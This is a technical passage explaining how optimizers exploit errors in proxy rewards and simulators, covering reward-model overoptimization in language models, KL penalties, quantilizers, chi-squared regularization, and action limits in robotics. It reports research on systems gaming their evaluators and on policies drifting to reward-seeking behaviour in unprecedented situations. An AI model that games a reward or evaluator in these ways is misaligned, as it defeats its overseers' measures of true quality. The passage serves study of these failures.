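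Best-of-N has no explicit penalty for departing from the reference policy, but N limits how far it can depart. If no two outputs have the same proxy score, best-of-N makes an output N × u^(N−1) times as likely as the reference policy does, where u is the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs. The average of log u over those outputs is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, the upper limit given earlier. Increasing N from 1,000 to 60,000 raises this limit only from 5.9 nats to 10.0.

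### How the true score changed with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, a design that Coste and colleagues later adopted for their ensembles. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then searched for high proxy scores, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

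If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score over the reference policy:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. In both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls without limit. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

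The formulas also suggest that best-of-N, whose gain peaks at d = a/(2b), would lose the whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion. For reinforcement learning, the gain would disappear at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so distance grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for about 2.7 times as long as the best stopping point would then undo all the progress.

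Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to outputs that drift away from the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so gold scores fell more slowly when they were used. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

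Scores on individual questions were much less regular than the averages. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was that a pothole lets water through and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model also has exploitable errors.

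In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty acted much like early stopping, because training settled closer to the reference policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a penalty can keep the true score from falling however long training runs, but only if its coefficient β is large enough for training to settle before the true score peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show where that peak is.

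Some developers avoid a separate reward model by training the language model directly on pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that this method also leads to overoptimization. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a formula quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

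### When rare errors are enormous

Whether a KL penalty can work depends partly on the tails of the evaluator's errors. In the earlier model of the optimizer's curse, quality and error are independent normal variables with variance 1. The best policy for a given β then has an average true score of 1/β, an average proxy score of 2/β and a KL divergence of 1/β². The true score follows the best-of-N formula with b equal to zero, so it keeps rising as β shrinks.

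Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version. If true quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

When proxy scores have heavy tails, a policy can achieve any average proxy score with a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as desired, by relying on sufficiently rare and large scores. Suppose that proxy scores under the reference policy exceed t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. A new policy raises the probability of exceeding 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If the new policy instead raised the probability of exceeding a million to one in 100,000, the average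 would also rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.00015 nats.

If the tail were light, with the probability of exceeding t equal to e^(−t), both versions would diverge from the reference policy by about 10 nats. The extreme scores would be so improbable under that policy that raising their probability would add as much divergence as using them less often would remove.

In the heavy-tailed example, the new policy matches the reference policy at least 99.9% of the time. If true quality has light tails, such a small departure can hardly change average true quality, so almost all of the gain in proxy score comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With a fixed β, they think the proxy score and the KL divergence will more likely both keep growing, which may still improve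 true quality. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. Once the proxy score is large, a policy can gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, just as capping it helps with randomized simulators.

They also tested two real reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The scores that the OpenAssistant model gave to random text, and those that Starling gave to text from a chat model, were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. Because random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, the researchers searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat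 model was so unlikely to produce this text that a model producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.4 nats. The average score would rise by only about 0.02. Picking the best of a million answers gives a divergence of at most 12.8 nats.

These tests suggest that the two models' errors also have light tails, but they don't establish independence. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption, and they conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

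### Limiting how much likelier any output can become

A KL limit applies to an average, so a policy can still depart very far from the reference policy on a few outputs. Under a limit of 4.6 nats, a policy can produce an exploit 57% of the time even if the reference policy produces it only once in 10,000 outputs.

A quantilizer is stricter, because it limits each output's probability separately. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the outputs' relative probabilities. No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. If an exploit's reference probability is p = 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most p/q, or 1%. This quantilizer's KL divergence is 4.6 nats, the same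 as that of the policy that uses the exploit 57% of the time.

*Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion of the idea, mentions a simple approximation that draws N candidates and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The chance of picking an exploit is then at most p/q at any search budget, because N draws contain N × p exploits on average and each has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked. With p = 0.0001, q = 0.01 and 10,000 draws, the program picks from the top 100, which include one exploit on average, so it has a 1% chance of picking an exploit. Best-of-N would pick one 63% of the time.

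The next table applies quantilizers to the earlier pool, in which one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that has the highest proxy score but a true score of zero.

| Top fraction (q) | Chance of picking the exploit | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.87 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 2.16 |
| 0.0002 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.00 |

In the same pool, best-of-N reached 2.07 with 1,000 candidates and fell to 1.00 with 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 does slightly better than best-of-1,000, and adding candidates does not make it worse. But the proxy score improves all the way down the table as the designer lowers q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering q appears to improve performance while the risk grows, and that the failure may come suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted reference distribution would come from. If the exploit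 is already common, as with the vocabulary that fooled Wahi's judge, p/q may exceed 1, which makes the limit meaningless.

An unlikely exploit can still do a lot of expected damage. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's article, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times as much damage on average as its reference policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much. If the one-in-10,000 exploit does 1,000 points of damage, the reference policy does 0.1 points of damage per output on average, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do 10.

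The theory behind this bound also needs the proxy score to err in one direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses a proxy score that overstates the true score by k on average under the reference policy. If the proxy never understates the true score, the quantilizer's average true score is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee when nothing else is known about the errors. The guarantee disappears if the proxy can understate some outputs by arbitrarily large amounts, because large understatements of ordinary outputs could then offset equally large overstatements of the top ones, leaving the average error small.

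Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, with its average forward lean as the proxy. A conventional reinforcement learner made the robot lean forward and fall over. On all three tasks, the conventional learner reached a high proxy score but a low true score, and the quantilizers did better.

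The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation of all the demonstrations. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but on the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A small q needs many demonstrations, and the pinball dataset had only 380 games, so the top 1% contained about four.

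Making decisions in sequence creates a further problem, because the increases in probability multiply. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 acts separately at each of ten steps, it can make a sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the reference behaviour. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequential problems and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

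### Chi-squared regularization

A quantilizer ignores differences in score within the top fraction. Chi-squared regularization still favours higher scores there, but limits how much likelier any output can become. It replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ × average under π_ref of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

Squaring penalises very large ratios heavily. This divergence is 49.5 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01 and about 1,650 for the policy that uses the exploit 57% of the time, although both have the same KL divergence.

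Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism that applies this regularization when a language model answers a question, without retraining the model. The best policy under the chi-squared charge multiplies an output's reference probability by

w(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β

or by zero if r(y) is below the cut-off λ. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL charge it rises exponentially.

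The algorithm first draws N answers from the language model and scores them. It then finds the λ that makes their average weight 1. Next, it goes through a set of N answers in order, accepting each answer y with probability w(y)/M, where w(y) is the answer's weight and M is the weight of an answer with the maximum possible score. It returns the first answer it accepts. In their experiments, the researchers used the same answers for both stages and returned the best-of-N choice if the algorithm accepted none.

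Suppose five answers score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and β is 2. The cut-off is then 4.67, and the weights are 0, 0, 0.67, 1.67 and 2.67, which average 1. The target policy never returns the two lowest-scoring answers and returns the highest-scoring one 53% of the time.

No output can become more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy, where M is at most the maximum score divided by β, plus 1. With a maximum score of 10 and β = 0.1, M is at most 101, so a one-in-10,000 exploit has at most about a 1% chance, much as with the quantilizer. Once the algorithm has enough candidates to estimate λ and accept an answer, adding more hardly changes its behaviour. With a KL penalty, the corresponding ratio could be as large as e^100, and sampling from the best policy this way would take a similarly infeasible number of draws.

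### What the guarantee requires

The theoretical guarantee depends on ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, and on the coverage coefficient C. For a policy π, C is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over π's own outputs. If one in 50 of the reference policy's answers is good, a policy that returns only those good answers has C = 50.

The reward model's average error under π equals the average, under the reference policy, of the ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(C × ε²). A low chi-squared divergence means a low C, so it limits the average error. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β and enough candidates, InferenceTimePessimism falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times √(C × ε²), where C is computed for the comparison policy. No method that relies on sampling and scoring can improve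 on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

The corresponding limit for best-of-N includes the term √(N × ε²), which grows with N. Suppose the only error is a 10-point overstatement on one output in 10,000, so ε² is 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for InferenceTimePessimism is 0.7 if C is 50, while the best-of-N term is 10 at 10,000 candidates. But if the reference policy produces a good answer only once in a million tries, C is a million and the InferenceTimePessimism limit rises to 100, which is too large to be useful on a 10-point scale. Staying close to the reference policy works well only if that policy produces good answers reasonably often.

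Huang and colleagues say the method does not degrade as N grows, but the proof only gives a lower bound on the true score at each β. The score could still fall towards that bound as N grows, but not below it. Pessimistic planning with a large enough penalty offers a similar guarantee.

### Results on school maths problems

The main experiments used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the true score is whether the final answer is correct. The table gives the relative change in accuracy at N = 8,192 compared with a single answer from the language model. OASST was the smallest of the four reward models and ARMO-RM the largest.

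| Language model | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimism, ARMO-RM | Best-of-N, ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N made every language model less accurate than answering once without search. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's kept rising. With the strong reward model, best-of-N was more accurate than InferenceTimePessimism in all four cases, and on Mistral-7B pessimism lost about a sixth of the gain. Huang and colleagues examined one problem in detail and found that the highest ARMO-RM scores all belonged to correct answers. In such a case, more search does no harm and pessimism only discards good candidates.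 The results were closer with the other two reward models. Pessimism was ahead by up to 3 points with one, and the two methods were within about 1 point of each other with the other.

The table's comparison favours pessimism by using the best β for each combination but a fixed N for best-of-N. The researchers report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is also well chosen. The practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that, once β is chosen, a designer can use as many candidates as the budget allows, whereas best-of-N requires choosing N in advance. But avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning β. When β was very small, accuracy sometimes dipped because the algorithm accepted no candidates and fell back on best-of-N.

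OASST appears to be the same OpenAssistant model for which Kwa and colleagues found approximately normal scores on random text, but best-of-N still overoptimized it on maths problems. Light-tailed scores on random text are therefore weak evidence that a search through plausible answers is safe.

### Plans that resemble past experience

In planning, the reference can be a collection of recorded behaviour instead of a policy. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for such a reference with a simulated chemical reactor. A planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by adjusting three valves. It used a world model learned from recordings of a conventional controller. Its plan changed the valve settings abruptly, and the world model's predictions for that plan were badly wrong. When the researchers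 applied the plan to the reactor, the pressure exceeded the 300 kPa limit.

Their remedy uses a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from its input. They train it on short stretches of recorded states and actions with noise added. If x is a stretch of a proposed plan and g(x) is the network's cleaned-up version, the planner maximizes

predicted reward − α × sum over stretches of ‖g(x) − x‖²

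The autoencoder g should change a familiar stretch x of the plan very little and an unfamiliar one a lot. In theory, g(x) − x points towards stretches that are more common in the recordings, so the penalty pulls the plan back towards the world model's training data. A KL penalty on actions can miss an unfamiliar state reached through ordinary actions, whereas the autoencoder checks states and actions together.

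The researchers tested the penalty with two planners on the simulated half-cheetah, using world models trained for 300 episodes. One planner, the cross-entropy method, samples many plans and repeatedly concentrates on the best ones. The other, Adam, follows the gradient of the predicted reward and optimizes much more efficiently.

| Planner | Average return without penalty | Average return with penalty |
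|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Adam | Failed | 12,796 |

Without the penalty, the stronger planner, Adam, produced plans that drove the MuJoCo simulator, which stood in for reality, into unstable states. The world model in these tests was already an ensemble, so averaging over several networks was not enough to prevent this. The gain for the cross-entropy method is less certain, since the returns varied by about 3,000 around each average. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the world model was accurate enough that the penalty made no noticeable difference.

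Boney and colleagues argue that planning will not exploit the autoencoder's errors, because the network learns the direction towards familiar data instead of a score for familiarity. This argument is weaker for the method they used, which turns the network's correction into a score and subtracts it from the reward. An unfamiliar plan that the network leaves unchanged would receive no penalty. Their experiments tested ordinary planning runs and did not deliberately search for such plans. The penalty also discourages useful new behaviour, because it lowers the reward for unfamiliar plans.

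### When the reference is itself an imitation

The reference policy is often a learned imitation of people whom the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to the imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because the data can't rule it out. KL(person‖imitator), the divergence that training measures, is only 0.001. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the person, KL(policy‖person), is infinite.

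The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. It assumes an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could describe the person's behaviour. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. For every program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event happens and then pursues the highest possible reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until the event happens, so earlier data doesn't change their relative weight.

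When the event happens, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the reward-seeking behaviour. A new policy can adopt that behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 100, this is about 69 nats over the rest of the agent's existence, which an allowance of 0.01 nats per action would cover after about 7,000 actions. Simple events and simple goals need fewer extra instructions, so exploiting them requires the least divergence.

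More data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Quantilizers and chi-squared regularization have the same weakness, because they limit how much an action's probability can grow relative to the imitator's. If the imitator already gives a bad action far too high a probability, a hundredfold limit may allow a lot of bad behaviour. Hard limits on the available actions avoid this particular problem because they exclude an action whatever its probability.

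Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. But they found that the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, tended not to rule out simple behaviours. A policy trained with a KL penalty towards that model exploited this tendency, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

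One proposal is to replace the reference policy with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. An ordinary imitator gives some probability to any action that the person might take, and a policy that stays close to it can exploit that uncertainty. The proposed imitator prevents this by avoiding any action that the person might not take. In theory this solves the problem, but it means interrupting people whenever something new happens. The exact method takes too much computation to run, and nobody yet has an approximation good enough to test.

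## Restricting the actions a search may use

A search can still choose an exploit that gains more points than a penalty removes, such as one that adds 1,000 points when the penalty for unfamiliar behaviour is 50. A hard limit removes the exploit from the candidates, whatever its score. The designer can set bounds on each action, send the policy's commands through a trusted controller, or allow only actions that resemble recorded ones.

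### Bounds on single actions

Clipping replaces any value in the policy's raw output that falls outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. If the torque limit is 10 newton-metres, a command of 500 becomes 10. This removes exploits that need extreme values. For example, a low enough cap on braking force would have prevented the overflow in Feldt's brake simulation. A rate limit instead bounds how much a command can change between steps, which excludes sudden jumps that a simulated motor can follow but a real one can't.

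*On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of a similar limit on a robot arm with seven joints. The policy set a target position for each joint 60 times a second to move the arm's hand to a given point. When it could choose any position within a joint's range, it always succeeded in simulation but in only 6% of trials on the real arm. The policy's commands violated the arm's motion limits, such as those on acceleration, at every step. When each new target had to be close to the joint's current position, the policy still always succeeded in simulation, and its success rate on the real arm rose to 86%.

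The real arm also had a rate limiter, which the simulator lacked, so policies could practise movements that the real arm would alter. But adding the rate limiter to the simulator made learning much worse. Aljalbout and colleagues think this is because the result of an action then depended on earlier commands, which the policy could not observe. Giving the policy its previous command as an input might help.

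### Commands through a trusted controller

A policy that sets motor torques directly can exploit any error in how the simulated joints respond to them. To prevent this, a designer can let the policy choose only a target position or velocity for each joint and leave the torque to a conventional controller, which computes

torque = K × (target position − actual position) + D × (target velocity − actual velocity)

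The constants K and D set the joint's stiffness and damping. If a real joint has more friction than the simulated one, it falls behind its target and the controller increases the torque. Restricting the search to this controller excludes torque patterns the controller would not produce, including many that work only with the simulator's exact friction and masses.

Aljalbout and colleagues compared 13 types of command, training more than 250 policies to reach a point or push a box. The table gives success rates for six of these types.

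| What the policy sets | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torques | 100% | 64% | 40% | Unsafe to run |
| Joint positions | 100% | 6% | 87% | 4% |
| Joint positions, close to current ones | 100% | 86% | 99% | 48% |
| Joint velocities | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Hand position | 99% | 25% | 100% | 57% |
| Hand velocity | 100% | 43% | 99% | 73% |

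Simulated reaching scores were almost identical, so they did not predict the differences on the real arm. Joint velocities worked best, but a controller alone did not ensure good transfer. On the reaching task, unrestricted joint positions transferred far worse than raw torques. To get these results, the researchers tried more than 1,500 policies on the real arm while tuning their setup.

In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when a robot arm used a camera to find and lift a block. All four types of command succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation. In 12 real trials of each type, joint velocities and small changes in joint position succeeded every time, small changes in the hand's pose succeeded 42% of the time, and hand velocities never succeeded. Software must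 convert hand commands into joint movements. Azimi and colleagues suggest that errors in the arm's assumed dimensions distort this conversion, and that it can require abrupt movements that only simulated motors can perform. An extra layer of software can therefore introduce new differences between simulation and reality.

### Permitted actions in a harmful sequence

A sequence of actions can exploit a simulator even when every action stays within its limits. Suppose a robot has 25 time steps to cross a floor, and each motor command must be one of ten values, spaced 0.2 apart from −0.9 to 0.9. Its best legitimate gait covers 50 cm. Because of an error in the simulator, the robot also slides forward 3 cm whenever the command changes sign. Alternating between −0.1 and 0.1 changes the sign 24 times, so the simulated robot travels 72 cm, while a real one would tremble on the spot.

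Tighter clipping would not help, because the exploit alternates between −0.1 and 0.1, which are already the smallest commands in magnitude. Tighter clipping would also slow the legitimate gait, making the exploit relatively more rewarding. A rate limit of 0.2 per step would still allow the alternation, and a stricter limit would prevent the command from changing at all.

Limiting individual actions still leaves a search many possible sequences. Ten values per step over 25 steps give 10^25 sequences, which would take about 300 billion years to try at a million per second. Even if −0.1 and 0.1 were the only permitted values, there would be about 34 million sequences, including the exploit. Box surfing in the hide-and-seek game also consisted of permitted actions.

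A controller can block some exploits of this type. When a policy sets a joint's velocity, the joint's position depends on the sum of those velocities over time, so rapid alternations largely cancel out. Azimi and colleagues suggest that this is why joint-velocity commands produced the smoothest movements. Velocity control would not stop an exploit that used slow, smooth movements.

### Actions seen in the data

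When a policy learns only from recordings, the designer can exclude actions that nobody has tried. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, updates each value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

If the program overestimates an untried action, that action may supply the highest value, and no new data will correct the mistake.

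Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, solve this by taking the highest value only over actions recorded in state s′. They prove that if the number of states is finite, each action in a given state always has the same result, and the recordings cover whole episodes, the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that made the recordings. If results vary by chance, the method may need an unlimited number of recordings to estimate values exactly.

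Exact states rarely recur in continuous problems, so the practical version, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a network to generate actions like those recorded in similar states. BCQ draws n actions from this network, uses a second network to adjust each by at most a set amount, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In tests on simulated robots, BCQ did at least as well on every task as the policy that made the recordings.

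*PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) builds the limit into the policy's output. It trains one network to compress recorded actions into short codes and another, the decoder, to turn the codes back into actions. The policy outputs a code whose numbers must each lie between −2 and 2. Since the codes follow a standard normal distribution, this range covers two standard deviations either side of the mean, and most codes in it should decode into actions like the recorded ones. The policy can still choose a good action that was rare in the recordings, whereas a KL penalty would push it towards common ones.

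Planners can search a restricted space in the same way. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained a policy on recordings to turn random noise into a short series of actions. Their planner searches for the noise whose actions score best in a world model. The table gives average success rates on 30 datasets, 12 for moving through mazes and 18 for handling objects.

| Search | Mazes | Objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
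| None | 57.5% | 8.3% | 28.0% |
| Cross-entropy method, raw actions | 22.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Cross-entropy method, noise | 53.2% | 31.5% | 40.2% |
| Evolutionary search, noise | 72.2% | 38.7% | 52.1% |

Searching over raw actions did much worse than not searching, which Hu and Xu attribute to the planner exploiting unfamiliar actions. Searching over noise with the same method quadrupled the success rate, although it still did slightly worse than no search on mazes.

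A model can still rank actions wrongly when the search is limited to familiar ones. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners that score a plan by how close its predicted result is to a picture of the goal. In one case, the model predicted that a plan would open a door, but the door stopped halfway. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they limited the planner to 100 short action sequences from demonstrations that began and ended in similar positions. When the model chose among these sequences, the planner solved at most 87 of 168 tasks. Averaging the 30 closest sequences without using the model solved 127.

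The scoring rule itself was sound. Given one successful and one failed plan, it ranked the successful one higher 94% of the time when it scored the real results, but only 54% of the time when it scored the model's predictions. The search therefore still favoured sequences that the model overrated, even when it chose only among familiar ones.

### Tying a policy to its planner

TD-MPC2, a widely used planner, combines a world model with a learned policy and value function. The planner searches for a short action sequence and uses the value function to estimate the reward after the sequence ends. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that these estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot but 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 action dimensions. The planner chooses the actions the robot performs, but the value function also has to judge the policy's actions.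 If the planner never tries those actions, no data corrects their values.

Lin and colleagues train the policy to favour actions that the planner has chosen before. This penalises the policy but doesn't restrict the planner, which can still try any action. The penalty more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid movement tasks. In later tests by Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (*Beyond Policy Alignment*, 2026), it raised the return on running from 196 to 852 but made no real difference on a hard balancing task, where the return was 102 without it and 98 with it. When they added several changes, including pessimism about uncertain values, the balancing return rose to 387, with large differences between runs, but the running return fell to 658.

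An earlier method restricted the planner itself. Lin and colleagues argue that this limits exploration, and note that the method performed worse than the original, unrestricted TD-MPC. A planner that keeps acting in the real environment can learn from its mistakes there, so a hard limit is less necessary than it is for a planner that has only recorded data.

### When the best solution lies outside the limits

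A search can find only the best solution its limits allow. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline methods failed to outperform a policy when given recordings from that policy alone. When the data sets the limits, varied recordings leave the most room for improvement because the search can combine the best parts of different attempts.

PLAS has an optional layer that can move each decoded action slightly outside the familiar range. Zhou and colleagues expect the layer to help when the recordings are poor and similar actions have similar results. It is unnecessary when the recordings cover enough good actions.

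The best choice of controller also depends on the task. Azimi and colleagues cite studies of walking robots in which policies that set torques directly did better than those that set joint positions. In one of these studies, the torque policies transferred better to a real two-legged robot. A designer who applied the results of the arm experiments to walking robots might exclude the better option. The designer could not see this from the search results, because the search scores only permitted candidates. To measure the loss, the designer would have to relax the limit, search again and test the new winner on a real robot.

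### Capping an exploit or delaying it

Some limits cap how much an exploit can gain, however long the search runs. A cap protects the true score only if it is lower than what a legitimate solution can earn. Suppose each false slide in the floor example were worth 1 cm instead of 3. In 25 steps, the slides could add at most 24 cm. Once the search has found the legitimate gait, any winner must score at least 50 cm, so at least 26 cm of its distance must be real. With 3 cm slides, the cap is 72 cm, so all of a winner's distance could be false.

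Other limits only make an exploit harder to find. If a limit reduces an exploit's frequency from one in 10,000 candidates to one in a million, random sampling takes a million draws instead of 10,000 to have a 63% chance of finding it. BCQ's limit can weaken in this way, because BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning as the program draws more actions and allows larger adjustments.

In *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) tested a simpler version of BCQ that draws N actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and takes the one with the highest estimated value, without adjusting it. In theory, a larger N never lowers the return if the model and the values are exact. In tests on simulated walking robots with N from 5 to 400, the true return rose with N on some datasets but tended to fall on recordings that mixed a half-trained policy with a fully trained one.

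Ghasemipour and colleagues explain that the model of recorded behaviour is imperfect, so drawing more actions (a larger N) raises the chance of getting an unfamiliar one with an inflated value. If the model generates such an action once in 1,000 draws, the chance of drawing it at a given step is 0.5% with 5 draws and 33% with 400. A quantilizer avoids this growth because it picks at random from the top fraction of actions.

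PLAS keeps its codes within a fixed range, so its limit doesn't weaken as training continues, but any bad action within that range remains available. Hu and Xu's evolutionary search sets no such range for the noise, so a long enough run could drift towards noise unlike any the policy saw in training. They varied the number of iterations on three datasets, and more iterations generally raised the success rate.

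## Training a simulator against its exploiters

Limiting actions leaves the simulator's errors in place, so a search can still use any exploit made of permitted actions. Hardening changes the simulator or evaluator so that the exploit no longer gets a high score. Engineers often do this by hand, for example by patching a test suite or correcting mislabelled training data, but they have to find the error first. In automatic hardening, two programs repeatedly take turns. One searches for candidates that score too well, and the other adjusts the simulator or its learned score to lower those candidates' scores.

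Researchers use such games for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Some want a policy that still works when an opponent interferes with the simulator. The simulator can stay inaccurate as long as the policy doesn't depend on its details. Others want a simulator that is accurate in the situations a search reaches. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other, since a policy that withstands every push may still rely on an error in the simulated floor, and a policy trained in a perfect simulator may still fall when it is pushed in a way it didn't encounter in training.

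### An opponent that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat a simulator's errors as unexpected forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is an extra force against the movement of the robot's feet. They therefore trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the simulated robot at chosen points, such as the torso and feet of a half-cheetah. If μ is the robot's policy and ν is the adversary's, training looks for

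max over μ of min over ν of the expected total reward

The adversary loses a point whenever the robot gains one. Training improves the robot's policy for a while with the adversary fixed, then the adversary with the robot's policy fixed, and repeats.

The method resembles domain randomization, except that a trained opponent chooses the disturbances. The most similar method is EPOpt, which trains on the worst random draws. The designer sets the adversary's maximum force. At zero, the method is the same as ordinary training, and if the force is too great, the robot always fails and learns nothing.

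Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. On the half-cheetah, the best policy trained with an adversary earned 5,444 points, compared with 5,093 for the best policy trained without one. On a two-legged walker, the figures were 5,854 and 5,418, and on two other robots the scores were nearly equal. Policies trained with an adversary also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction. All the tests took place in simulation, so they don't show how well the policies would transfer to a real robot.

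Random-looking pushes may not remove an exploit. For example, an adversary could push backwards on the simulated robot that slid forward 3 cm whenever its command changed sign. This would reduce the distance gained by both sliding and normal walking, so sliding might still move the robot farther.

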